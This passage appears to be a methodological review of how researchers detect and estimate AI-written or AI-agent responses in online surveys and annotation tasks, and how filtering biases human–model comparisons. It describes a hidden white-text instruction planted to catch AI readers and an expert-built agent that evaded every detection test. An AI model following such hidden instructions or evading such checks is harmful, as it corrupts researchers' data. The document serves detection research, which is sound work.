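For the main study, the team blocked copying and pasting, and 4.7% of participants attempted it. The team also hid an instruction to include the word "hazelnut", using white text on a white background that people wouldn't see but a program reading the page would. Sixteen participants (1.6%) followed it. An automatic bot check gave 2.7% of participants a suspicious score, including only two of those 16. The team still found identical nonsensical answers from people who had passed these checks, so the low rates in the main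 study are no more reliable as estimates of AI use than the 45% from the pilot.

Keystroke records give a figure between these extremes. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) draws on records from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. It estimates that about 9% gave answers consistent with AI help or with someone else writing for them, although the researchers had tried to deter this.

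### Estimates that rest on resemblance

*Participant Use of Artificial Intelligence in Online Focus Groups* (Stafford, Preston and Pike, 2024) used a similarity filter to estimate AI use. The researchers held 12 online discussions about hunger, fullness and body image in May and June 2023. Of the 78 participants, 42 typed at least one answer in the chat box instead of speaking. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT and compared its answers with the participants'. Nine of the 42 (21%, the published figure) had an average similarity of at least 10%.

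They measured similarity by counting the single letters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. With the software they used, the score is

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer text)

Turning a short text into a long one takes at least as many insertions as the difference in length, so the similarity score cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. Suppose ChatGPT's answer has 1,500 characters. A participant who pastes a 100-character sentence from it scores at most 6.7% and escapes detection. Someone who writes 250 characters unaided can score up to 16.7%, and will probably come close to that by chance, because most of their letters will occur in the same order somewhere in the longer text. The highest scores of the nine suspects were between 12.9% and 17.3%, which long answers by honest participants might also reach.

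The threshold has no connection with AI either. Stafford and colleagues borrowed it from a *British Medical Journal* rule for identifying articles that repeat earlier publications. They defend the low value by arguing that participants may have used other models or prompts and pasted only parts of an answer. Those are good reasons to expect AI text to score low, but they don't show that text written without AI scores even lower.

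Some of the nine probably did use a chatbot. One answer about overeating warned that "everyone's experience may be different", which is odd in a description of one's own feelings. Six of the nine were in the same discussion, which is hard to explain by writing style alone and might mean that a group had joined for the £10 voucher. The researchers call the nine only potential AI users and discuss at length how unreliable such identification is. The 21% leaves out everyone who spoke, and the nine make up 11.5% of all participants.

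A much larger poll gives a much lower figure. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults, conducted through an online marketplace in November 2024. When asked what politicians should know about their situation, 1% gave an answer that Pew classed as "probable AI". Far more people gave other kinds of false answers, such as the 10% who claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

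The 1% estimate also relies on resemblance, but to a description of AI writing rather than to reference answers. GPT-4o sorted the answers using instructions that listed formal language, very good grammar and repetition of the question's wording as signs of AI. Pew Research Center had checked GPT-4o's sorting against 1,200 answers sorted by people, but it added the AI category only after they had finished. The check therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4o mistook formal human writing for AI writing. Mercer mentions that GPT-4o may also have missed subtler AI answers.

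### Agents that complete whole surveys

Since 2025, much of the debate has been about AI agents that fill in surveys by themselves. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one and published the results in November 2025. He argues in the abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a person. His experiment showed that an agent can pass as a participant, but it didn't measure how many agents are taking surveys.

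Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reply to Westwood* and distinguish three things that they think the debate has mixed up. A person may use a model to help with answers, a person may give an agent a survey link, or an agent may maintain a platform account without any human involvement. The last is much harder than the other two, because platforms such as Prolific check identities and track an account's behaviour across many studies. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. The journal that had published his paper rejected their reply. One of the five is employed by Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, though both also helped to write the study that found AI use by a third of Prolific's workers.

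Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts how a researcher, Litman, traced suspected bots to people in other countries who spoke little English and took surveys for money. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) withdraws a more recent suggestion, by the same researchers who wrote it, that patterns in response times pointed to bots in one of their Prolific datasets. They now accept that such patterns can't establish this.

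Two attempts to count AI agents produced very different results. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that distinguished three AI agents from people whose identity they had verified. They then surveyed participants on seven platforms. According to the preprint's abstract, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

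If the tests catch every agent, the correction formula turns these figures into 3.7% and 39.5%. But people may answer more carefully in person than at home. If 6% of honest online participants failed by accident, the best platform would have no agents. Inattention is less likely to explain a rate of 41%, though ordinary scripted bots could contribute to it.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. An automated check flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% from every other platform. Most of the flagged responses were of poor quality, whereas real AI agents that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly all measures. The flagged responses therefore probably came from old-fashioned bots rather than AI agents.

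Prolific developed this check and paid for the study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the check caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Even with no errors in 124 surveys, the false positive rate could be as high as 2.4%, so all the flags outside Mechanical Turk could be mistakes. The check could also be missing agents designed to avoid detection. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the study's claims because Prolific hasn't let them examine the check.

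The platforms' own reports have the same weakness. Gordon (2026) reports in *Authenticity checks* that Prolific's check for agents was 100% accurate in internal tests. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that fully autonomous agents make up less than 0.1% of CloudResearch's traffic, and he expects capable ones to become cheaper. He doesn't describe the detection method because that would help people who build agents. Both companies sell access to human participants, and their figures count only the agents the companies caught. Neither figure covers people who ask a chatbot for help, the main concern for most annotation work.

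### The estimates by method

| How the researchers identified AI use | Source | Sample | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for the task | Veselovsky and colleagues | 46 summaries, Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% |
| Classifier trained for the task | *Prevalence and Prevention* | 168 summaries, Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries | 33–35% |
| Participants' own reports | Zhang, Xu and Alvero | About 800 people, Prolific | People who had ever used AI for open questions | 34% |
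| Donated ChatGPT histories | Sehgal and colleagues | 408 workers, Prolific | Submissions of all kinds | 1% |
| Copying or pasting | Rilla and colleagues | Pilot study, Prolific | People who copied or pasted | 45% |
| Keystrokes | *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | 928 people, Prolific, 2025 | People whose text they could not have typed | 9% |
| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | Stafford and colleagues | 42 people, online discussions, 2023 | People who typed answers | 21% |
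| Style, as judged by GPT-4o | Mercer | 11,114 people, opt-in poll, 2024 | Answers to one question | 1% |
| Tests for AI agents | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Seven platforms | People who failed | 6–41% |
| Prolific's check for agents | *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | 5,200 people, ten platforms | Responses flagged | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| CloudResearch's monitoring | Robinson | Traffic on its platforms | Autonomous agents detected | Under 0.1% |

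Estimates of AI use based on similarity are especially hard to correct because the filter's false positive and false negative rates both depend on the question. In the surveys from 2021 to 2024, two methods gave estimates of 2% and 31% for the same answers. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter flagged a larger share of the old answers than of the new ones, so the correction formula gives a negative share of AI users.

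At a threshold of 0.85, the filter flagged 0.31% of the old answers and 4.3% of the new. The estimated share of new answers written by AI depends on what fraction of AI answers the filter catches, which nobody measured. If it catches all of them, AI wrote 4.0% of the new answers. If it catches half, the share is 8.0%, and if it catches 15%, the share is 27%.

The invented survey shows how an uncorrected count can mislead. The filter would flag 25.2% of the answers even if nobody used AI, because many unaided people agree with the model. A researcher who took this for the rate of AI use would conclude that the data badly needed filtering. When 20% of the workers do use AI, the filter flags 31.6%, only about six percentage points more.

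With the right error rates, the formula gives the correct share of AI users. The filter flags 25.2% of unaided workers' answers and 57.1% of AI users' answers, so the share is (0.316 − 0.252)/(0.571 − 0.252), or 20%. But measuring the 25.2% rate requires a sample of people who answered the same question without AI. A researcher with such a sample already has a human baseline and doesn't need to filter the other data to get one.

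## Evidence from pasting, keystrokes and self-report

Researchers who have no sample of unaided people can still examine how an answer was entered. *A Penny for Your Prompts* tests this approach on a realistic survey. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 250 American adults about drones and privacy. With the participants' consent, they recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks, tab switches, timing, and copied and pasted text.

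### Rules based on copying, pasting and admissions

After going through all the records, Xu and Malkin settled on three rules. They suspected AI use if a participant did any of the following:

- copied survey text and also pasted text from outside the survey, in passages of at least ten words
- pasted at least once for every open question
- admitted using AI when asked at the end.

A single copy or paste would have been a poor sign of AI use, since 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something. The first rule avoids flagging people who run their own answer through a grammar checker or paste a phrase from the question. The second can flag people who send a chatbot a screenshot, which involves no copying.

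| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| 5 minutes, pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | Rules not applicable |

The differences between the Prolific groups are based on counts of four, one and zero people, so they could easily be due to chance, unlike the gap between the platforms.

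It is less certain that AI wrote 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk submissions. Of the 49 participants, 20 had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) concludes that between 33% and 56.4% of accounts in two Mechanical Turk studies were probably "puppets", meaning that one person controlled several of them. Such a person might paste prepared text into many forms, whether or not AI wrote it. But 19 of the 49 admitted using AI, so AI use was probably common. Now that Mechanical Turk has closed, the 83.7% figure matters mainly for existing data.

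The Prolific results limit how often the rules can have been wrong on that platform. Even if all five flagged people wrote their own answers, the rules wrongly flagged only about 3% of the 150 participants, and deleting them could move a percentage by at most 3.3 points. (In a larger sample, the rate could turn out to be twice as high.)

### Comparing the rules with two readers

Two researchers also read the answers and separately rated how likely it was that AI had written them. Together they suspected 17.9%. The published figures imply that they rated about 168 people:

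| | Flagged by the rules | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the readers | 24 | 6 |
| Not suspected | 11 | 127 |

The rules had flagged 80% of the people the readers suspected. (They flagged 46 people in all, but only 35 appear here, perhaps because not everyone had to answer the question that the readers rated.)

Nobody knows whether the readers' impressions or the rules were correct about the other 17 people. The 11 whose answers looked human may have pasted AI text that read naturally, or text of their own. The six who left no trace may have retyped a chatbot's answer, or they may just write well. If the rules were right every time, a filter based on the readers' impressions would have missed 31% of the AI users, and one in five of the people it removed would have been honest.

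The errors would have been worse on Prolific alone, where most of those six people were. The rules flagged only five people there, while the readers suspected about nine, so at least four of those the readers suspected had left no trace of AI use.

The readers agreed fairly well on which answers they thought came from AI, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. This doesn't show that they were accurate, because they could have shared the same mistaken idea of how AI writes. They also rated flagged answers as more polished and detailed. If these qualities shaped their suspicions, honest people who write this way were most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

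### A test of similarity that isn't circular

On one open question, flagged answers had a median of 31 words, and the others had a median of 12. Flagged answers were also more similar to each other, with a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 among the rest.

Unlike the classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues used, the rules based on pasting and admitted AI use don't depend on an answer's text, so the answers they flag aren't necessarily alike.

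A researcher could use the same kind of data to test a similarity filter directly. They would collect reference answers from several models, score every participant's answer against them, and count how many unflagged answers the filter deletes and how many flagged ones it keeps. Xu and Malkin compared participants' answers only with one another, and suggest comparing them with model outputs as future work.

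Mistakes in the rules would usually make the filter look worse in this test than it is. Suppose the filter deletes 5% of honest answers and 60% of AI-written ones, and 3% of the unflagged answers are AI-written. The filter would then delete 0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 60%, or about 6.7%, of the unflagged answers. A low deletion rate among unflagged answers would therefore be good evidence that the filter rarely deletes honest ones.

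The drone survey isn't suitable for this test, because 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 unflagged people came from Prolific. Comparing the two groups is almost the same as comparing the two platforms. The Mechanical Turk answers may be alike partly because one person wrote several of them. Length also matters, since a longer answer has more room to cover the points in a model's reply. A fair test would compare people on the same platform, but Prolific had only five flagged people and Mechanical Turk only eight unflagged ones.

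The researchers may also have reintroduced some circularity when they chose the rules, because they could see the answers while inspecting the records by hand to check whether a threshold worked. Kuruvila and colleagues avoid this in their current trial by specifying beforehand the indices that combine keystrokes, pasting, tab switches and other signs.

Two odd questions in the drone survey provided another kind of similarity filter. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, compared with one of the 153 others. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of flagged participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". Excluding people for such answers would do little harm to a study of drones, because choice of dinner guest probably has little to do with views on privacy, but it would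 be a bad idea in a study of attitudes to science.

### Time, clicks and tab switches

Unusually fast completion was one of the most common reasons for suspicion among the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues. But in the drone survey, flagged participants took longer, with a median of 607 seconds compared with 372 for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Copying short questions into a chatbot and bringing back the answers may take longer than answering them directly. The number of mouse clicks was similar in both groups, averaging 72 for flagged participants and 69 for the others.

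Switching tabs was more common among flagged participants, but it is a poor rule for identifying them. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched at least as many times as there were open questions. This agreed with the main rules for 79.9% of participants, while flagging nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. The published scores imply that the tab rule caught 24 of the 46 people flagged by the main rules and also flagged 18 of the 153 others.

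Paste detection can miss AI use in multiple-choice tasks, because a worker can read a chatbot's answer and click the same option without pasting anything. Process data may then show only that the worker copied the question or left the page. If the worker photographs the screen with a phone, the data will show neither.

### Blocking paste

Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for the remaining 51 participants, all on Mechanical Turk. They judged from the answers and other records that at least 27.5% of these participants may still have used AI, while 31.4% reported using it. Seven participants sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

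The drop from 83.7% to 27.5% probably exaggerates the effect of blocking, because blocking also made the main rules unusable and the second figure relies partly on the researchers' impressions. 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" when asked how companies should handle data. Some people who would otherwise have pasted a chatbot's answer may have typed anything that got them to the next page.

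Prolific suggests disabling copying and pasting, because doing so reduced AI use in the trial by Veselovsky and colleagues. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it, though they expect blocking to work better outside Mechanical Turk. Recording keeps the best evidence for a researcher who wants to filter without judging the answers. Blocking can also fail without leaving any sign, as when Rilla and colleagues found identical nonsense from participants who had never tried to paste.

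### What workers admit

Asking workers whether they used AI is easy, but in the drone survey it identified few people whom the rules on pasting had missed. On Mechanical Turk, those rules had already flagged 17 of the 19 people who admitted using AI in the ordinary version. Another 22 flagged people denied it. None of the 150 Prolific participants, including the five who were flagged, admitted using AI. All of them knew that their answer wouldn't affect their pay.

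An admission of AI use isn't always true, either, because someone who clicks at random will sometimes click "yes". Researchers may want to exclude such people anyway, but shouldn't count them as AI users.

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether workers would admit more if nobody could identify their answers. In July 2026 they asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 took part in a list experiment, in which people see several statements and report only how many are true of them. Some lists include the sensitive statement and others don't, so

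share who have used AI = average count with the statement − average count without it

This gave 14.2%, which is not reliably different from 11.3%. But of the 408 workers who donated their ChatGPT histories, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for at least one study. These workers all used ChatGPT every week, as did about 63% of survey respondents. If the surveyed weekly users were like the donors and nobody else had ever used AI, the true share would be 0.63 × 68.4%, or 43%.

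Forgetting may explain much of this gap. The donors had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who asked ChatGPT about one submission two years ago may not remember it or count it as help. Only 13.5% of the donors had used ChatGPT for at least 2% of their submissions, which is close to the share who admit using AI. The people who report using AI may therefore mostly be regular users.

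Regular users matter most for the data, since 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. By comparing process data across many studies, a platform could distinguish a worker who always pastes outside text from one who did so once, which a researcher with a single survey can't do.

### Keystrokes that don't match the text

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* uses an automatic rule to flag people who pasted text or made far fewer keystrokes than their answer required. The researchers then manually compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final answer to see whether that person could have typed it. A mismatch shows that the text came from elsewhere but not that AI wrote it.

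The 9% of participants who failed this check outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Excluding them would therefore lower the average by up to 0.09 × 1.5, or about 0.14 standard deviations. In the drone survey, 67% of flagged participants answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answered this question correctly, so many of the flagged participants had probably clicked an option without asking one. Whether AI users raise or lower the average score on a test of ability evidently depends on which questions they use AI to answer.

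To estimate false positives, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had 211 people take a survey in person. Their typing check flags unusually fast or uniform typing, too few keystrokes and implausible pasting, while allowing for autocomplete. It flagged none of these people, 1.5% of 200 Prolific participants and 37% of 100 people on Mechanical Turk. With no false positives among 211 people, the true rate is probably below 1.4%. The rate could be higher at home, where people have their own notes and software to paste from.

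The team also tested whether excluding participants brought a result closer to that of the verified people, who were tested in person. On average, the Mechanical Turk participants rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than the in-person participants did (2.33 compared with 0.86). When the team removed everyone who had failed any of five tests, most of them because of how they typed, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and chance could explain the remaining difference. The tests were mostly not based on participants' opinions, but if some of the people removed use AI and sincerely approve of it, the filter also removed genuine opinions.

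The hardest case is a worker who reads a chatbot's answer and retypes it. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) looks for pauses before complex passages, because people often pause there when composing text and rarely do when copying it. Condrey's classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on records from 4,971 writers. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest people would catch about 38% of those who retype. The classifier would probably also flag people who type up their own handwritten drafts. Condrey works for a company in this field, so independent tests would be useful.

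### AI agents

AI agents may leave different traces. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran agents from three companies through their survey 270 times. Gemini refused every time. Perplexity's agent entered its text by pasting, so the paste rules could catch it, and it got stuck where pasting was disabled. Claude's agent produced neither paste events nor ordinary keystrokes, which is a sign that no person typed the answers.

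Agents also answered more honestly than people. When asked at the end, they said they were AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. After a request not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 runs, while Perplexity completed seven of 30. Asking and then checking is therefore worthwhile. However, a person could instruct an agent to lie or build one that does, and agents have changed since February.

One expert who knew the tests used by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues built an agent that always evaded detection. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while human participants earned $1, so running it would have lost money. Agents built without knowledge of the tests always failed them, so the team recommends that researchers vary their tests.

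Secrecy makes the results harder to check, however. Westwood and Frederick estimated contamination from typing speed and pasting, and Rothschild and colleagues criticise them for not publishing their survey, sampling protocol or analysis. Researchers could keep a rule secret during data collection and publish it afterwards, if they use a different one next time.

### Whom process rules exclude

Filtering annotations by how people type or paste doesn't single out those who agree with a model, but it can still be biased because these habits differ between groups.

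Someone with limited English who copies a question into a translation program and pastes back a translated answer can break the first rule of the drone survey without using a chatbot. Someone who drafts every answer in a word processor breaks the second rule. Xu and Malkin think such drafting is uncommon because browsers also check spelling, and they suggest asking participants not to do it.

Assistive tools are a more serious problem. Dictation software can enter text without ordinary keystrokes, so a rule against too few keystrokes may flag people who find typing difficult. Kauffman, who began working on Mechanical Turk after a serious illness, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that companies marketed this kind of work to caregivers and people with disabilities. If 3% of honest participants dictate and the rule flags them all, removing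 them can change any percentage in the full sample by at most three points, but a study of disability could lose many of the people it is about.

Rules that flag fast typing affect young people most. Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and cognitive correlates of typing speed*, had 10,613 American adults copy one sentence. On computers, typing speed correlated −0.52 with age and 0.52 with a measure of mental speed. If a rule deleted the fastest 5% of honest typists, the average speed of those who remain would be about 0.11 standard deviations lower. The standard deviation of age was 16.6 years, so their average age would be 0.11 × 0.52 × 16.6 years higher, or slightly less than one year. That is negligible in most studies, and real rules should flag far fewer honest people.

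The device people use could matter more. In the same panel, 45% took the test on a smartphone, and they were younger, poorer and more often Hispanic than those on computers. Phone keyboards complete words automatically, so people type fewer keystrokes. A keystroke rule based on computer data could therefore exclude many of these smartphone users, unless it allows for autocomplete.

Measuring any of this requires responses whose authorship is certain. Before the drone survey, Xu and Malkin randomly assigned 88 students to use a chatbot or not, hoping to train a detector. But the students behaved too differently from online workers for this to work. For instance, they did not browse other sites during the survey. A better test would have verified people answer at home on their own devices and record their screens to show who used AI, but few people may agree to that.

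### Privacy

Process data can reveal things that participants decided not to share. In one case, a participant pasted text that included the words "Ask ChatGPT", then deleted those words before submitting the answer. They are the label of a button that appears when someone selects part of ChatGPT's reply. This is excellent evidence, but the researchers had it only because they recorded deleted text, which would also include a password pasted by mistake.

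Even keystroke timing is sensitive data. Hernandez and colleagues found that slower typists more often reported several illnesses and had more difficulty with everyday activities. *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* uses typing on trauma survivors' phones to study their later psychiatric problems. A participant who agrees to a survey about drones probably doesn't expect to hand over such data.

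WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* says that logs should record only input patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never sensitive content. The rules from the drone survey could mostly work this way. A script on the page could check whether copied text came from the survey and whether pasted text came from outside it, then save only the result and the number of words. The researcher could not then verify a flag by reading the text, which matters if a worker disputes it.

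Participants also need to know about the recording before they agree to it. Some will decline, and people who value their privacy may be especially likely to, which would bias a survey about privacy even before any filtering.

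## Effects on comparisons between people and models

Contamination with AI-written annotations makes people look more like models than they are, while a similarity filter makes them look less like models than they are. An experiment on labelling shows how large the effect of contamination can be. The evidence for the filter's effect comes from calculations and tests on old answers, because nobody seems to have measured it in a published comparison.

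### Labels that follow a model's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 Prolific workers. In the main task, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, choosing from 20 labels such as "employers" and "mistrust or skepticism". Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

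Without suggestions, the crowd gave 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When shown GPT-4's suggestions, it gave 81% to 87% of those labels, depending on how the page presented the suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against each set of human labels, using F1. For a given label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of it that the crowd agrees with, and recall (R) is the share of the crowd's uses that the model also finds. F1 combines the two:

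F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a crowd gives a label to 10 excerpts, and a model gives it to the same 10 and to 30 others. Measured against the crowd's labels, the model's precision is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.40. If workers who see the model's labels accept 20 of the 30 extra ones, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.86, although the model's labels have not changed.

In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted crowd's labels and 0.79 when measured against those of the crowd that had seen its labels. Llama's rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4 gained most on "health education and support", where its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The crowd with GPT-4's suggestions also found 19 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with four found by the unassisted crowd.

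Every worker in an assisted group saw the same list for every excerpt. When workers use AI secretly, only some of them do it, they consult different chatbots, and they may use them for only some items. However, they may copy a label without reading the text.

The variety of chatbots that workers use offers less protection against inflated model scores than one might expect. Llama's average F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.44 against the unassisted crowd's, so workers who copy from one model will probably raise another model's score too.

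The other is majority voting. Suppose a model gives an excerpt a label that 30% of unaided workers would choose. At least three of five unaided workers will choose it about 16% of the time. If one worker in five copies the model, each vote has a 44% chance of going to that label, which then wins a majority 39% of the time. The vote therefore increases the effect of copying from 14 percentage points to 23. Voting does reduce the effect for labels that hardly anyone would choose unaided. For a label that 5% would choose, the same amount of copying raises the chance of a majority from about zero to 9%.

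Common quality checks would also have missed the problem. Workers who were given suggestions failed the comprehension questions about as often as the others. They took longer per excerpt, partly because they had an extra question to answer. With suggestions, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Researchers normally read high agreement between workers as a sign of good data.

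Contamination can change several results in written answers. In the drone survey, Xu and Malkin found that flagged answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the others, so AI use made individual answers look richer even though the flagged answers were more alike as a group. Among unflagged participants, 29.6% asked for their data to be deleted, compared with 11.1% of flagged participants. If a fifth of a sample answered like the flagged group, the overall rate would fall from 29.6% to 25.9%. However, most flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so the platform may explain part of these differences.

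### An experiment with and without suspected AI users

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a warning protects people from a persuasive chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults on Prolific each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group got no warning, another saw a label saying the chatbot was AI, and a third group saw the label and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a warning, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the disclosure of intent.

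Some participants seem to have had a chatbot write their side of the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran each person's text through the AI-text detector Pangram 4, which flagged 92 people (6.1%). The rate was 0.7% for texts under 50 words and 18.7% for texts over 200, perhaps because AI users produce more text or because the detector misses short AI texts. They then repeated all their planned tests without those 92 people, a check they had not planned.

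| Effect on support for the policy, in points | All 1,500 | Without the 92 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Label, compared with no warning | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Disclosure of intent, compared with no warning | −6.77 | −7.19 |
| Disclosure of intent, compared with the label | −6.83 | −7.25 |

Removing the flagged people changed no conclusions. The estimated effect of disclosure grew by 0.42 points, about a third of its standard error. If the flagged people were spread evenly across the groups, these figures imply that disclosure had almost no effect on them. That would make sense if they weren't reading the conversation closely, but with only 92 people, the estimate is uncertain by about ten points either way.

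Filtering biases a treatment effect less than a comparison between people and a model, because a treatment effect is a difference between two groups of people. Random assignment puts similar numbers of AI users, and of honest people who write like a model, into each group. If the filter removes the same kinds of people from both groups, it shifts both averages by about the same amount, and the difference between them barely changes. In a comparison with a model, the filter shifts only the human average, so the whole shift appears in the measured difference.

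The cancellation can fail if the treatment affects who gets flagged. People who read the disclosure of intent sent slightly more messages than those without a warning (3.4 compared with 3.0), and Pangram flagged longer texts more often. The filter could therefore have removed more people from one group, or different kinds of people from each. A safer check would use only text written before the random assignment. This study had such text, because it asked participants what they would change about the world. But that check would miss people who used AI only for the conversation, and Pangram flagged 79 people based on their chat messages alone.

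If the treatment works differently on people who write like a model, removing them would give the correct effect only for the people who remain.

*When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compares AI and human responses to people seeking advice, used a weaker check. The researchers sent Pangram ten random batches of 40 participant comments, and it rated nine of the batches as human overall. This makes widespread AI use unlikely, but if a tenth of the comments were AI-written, a typical batch would contain four and might still be rated human. The check also can't show whether the results depend on AI-written comments.

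### A bias that nobody has measured

Studies have compared people and models on creativity, diversity of opinion, moral judgement and writing, but none appears to have reported the gap both with and without a similarity filter. The size of the bias in published comparisons is therefore unknown. It could be negligible in most of them, since many researchers don't use such filters and others delete only a few answers.

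The closest example is *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), which compares models with two sources of human answers. Wenger and Kenett gave people and 22 models standard tests of creativity, such as listing uses for a fork or naming ten unrelated words. They turned each participant's answers into a vector and measured how far apart the vectors were. Models' answers were much more alike than people's, even when the comparison included only seven models from different developers.

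The study's main human sample consisted of 114 people on Prolific, 12 of whom were removed for finishing in under five minutes or failing attention checks. Neither rule depends on how much an answer resembles a model's. Any AI-written answers among the remaining 102 people would probably have made people look more alike, so contamination is unlikely to explain why people's answers varied more than the models'. A similarity filter would have weakened this argument, because removing the people whose answers were closest to the models' could have made the remaining human answers more varied. Readers could not then tell how much of the gap came from the filter.

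Wenger and Kenett also addressed contamination directly by checking their results against answers that other researchers had collected in person, using the same tests, before language models became common.

### Designs that avoid the circle

Old answers like these are the cheapest remedy, but they exist mainly for standard tests and long-running surveys, and people's views and language may have changed since. Wenger and Kenett also point out that models may have learned from public datasets. A model trained on the old answers may produce similar ones, which would make the gap between people and models look too small.

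A researcher can instead supervise a small part of a new sample. In the invented survey with 1,000 workers, the true share of people who gave the model's answer was 40%, while the raw data gave 51% and the filtered data 29.8%. A supervised sample of 100 would have a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%, just narrow enough to cast doubt on both the raw and filtered figures. With 400 people, the interval would be about 35% to 45%. Supervision takes money and staff time. People who come to a laboratory may also differ from those who work online, so it is best to recruit the supervised group from the same population, or at least to weight it by age and education.

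*Whose Assessment of Distress?* used a content-blind filter on a larger sample. Aquilina, Li and Lin asked 321 people how much distress they saw in 1,198 Reddit posts, then compared their judgements with those of several models. The researchers checked for copied text, and had also banned AI use and blocked known AI browsers. On posts where the relevant community saw no distress or only mild distress, open-weight models (those that anyone can download) were right only 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because they overestimated the distress.

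A similarity filter could have distorted this result, because the choice of reference model can change which model seems closest to people. If the reference labels had come from one of the models that overestimated distress, the filter would have removed the annotators who saw the most distress. Compared with the remaining annotators, these models would have seemed to overestimate distress even more. Claude Opus 4 would have looked more accurate, because it more often erred in the other direction, underestimating distress relative to the community in 33.7% of posts and overestimating it in 9.6%.

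A rule against copying has this effect only if people who copy text also judge distress differently. The researchers could test this by comparing practice-round labels from the people they turned away, 38% of those who began, with labels from the people they admitted.

Researchers can also set the exclusion rules in advance, but these may exclude many participants. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compares how people and models deal with risk. Preregistered checks on attention and comprehension left 254 of 420 people in one experiment (a 40% loss) and 293 of 420 in the other (a 30% loss). The researchers also dropped 25 of 54 models because their answers were not competent or consistent enough. Keeping only careful, coherent respondents on both sides may make people and models look more alike than they usually are, whereas a similarity filter makes them look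 less alike.

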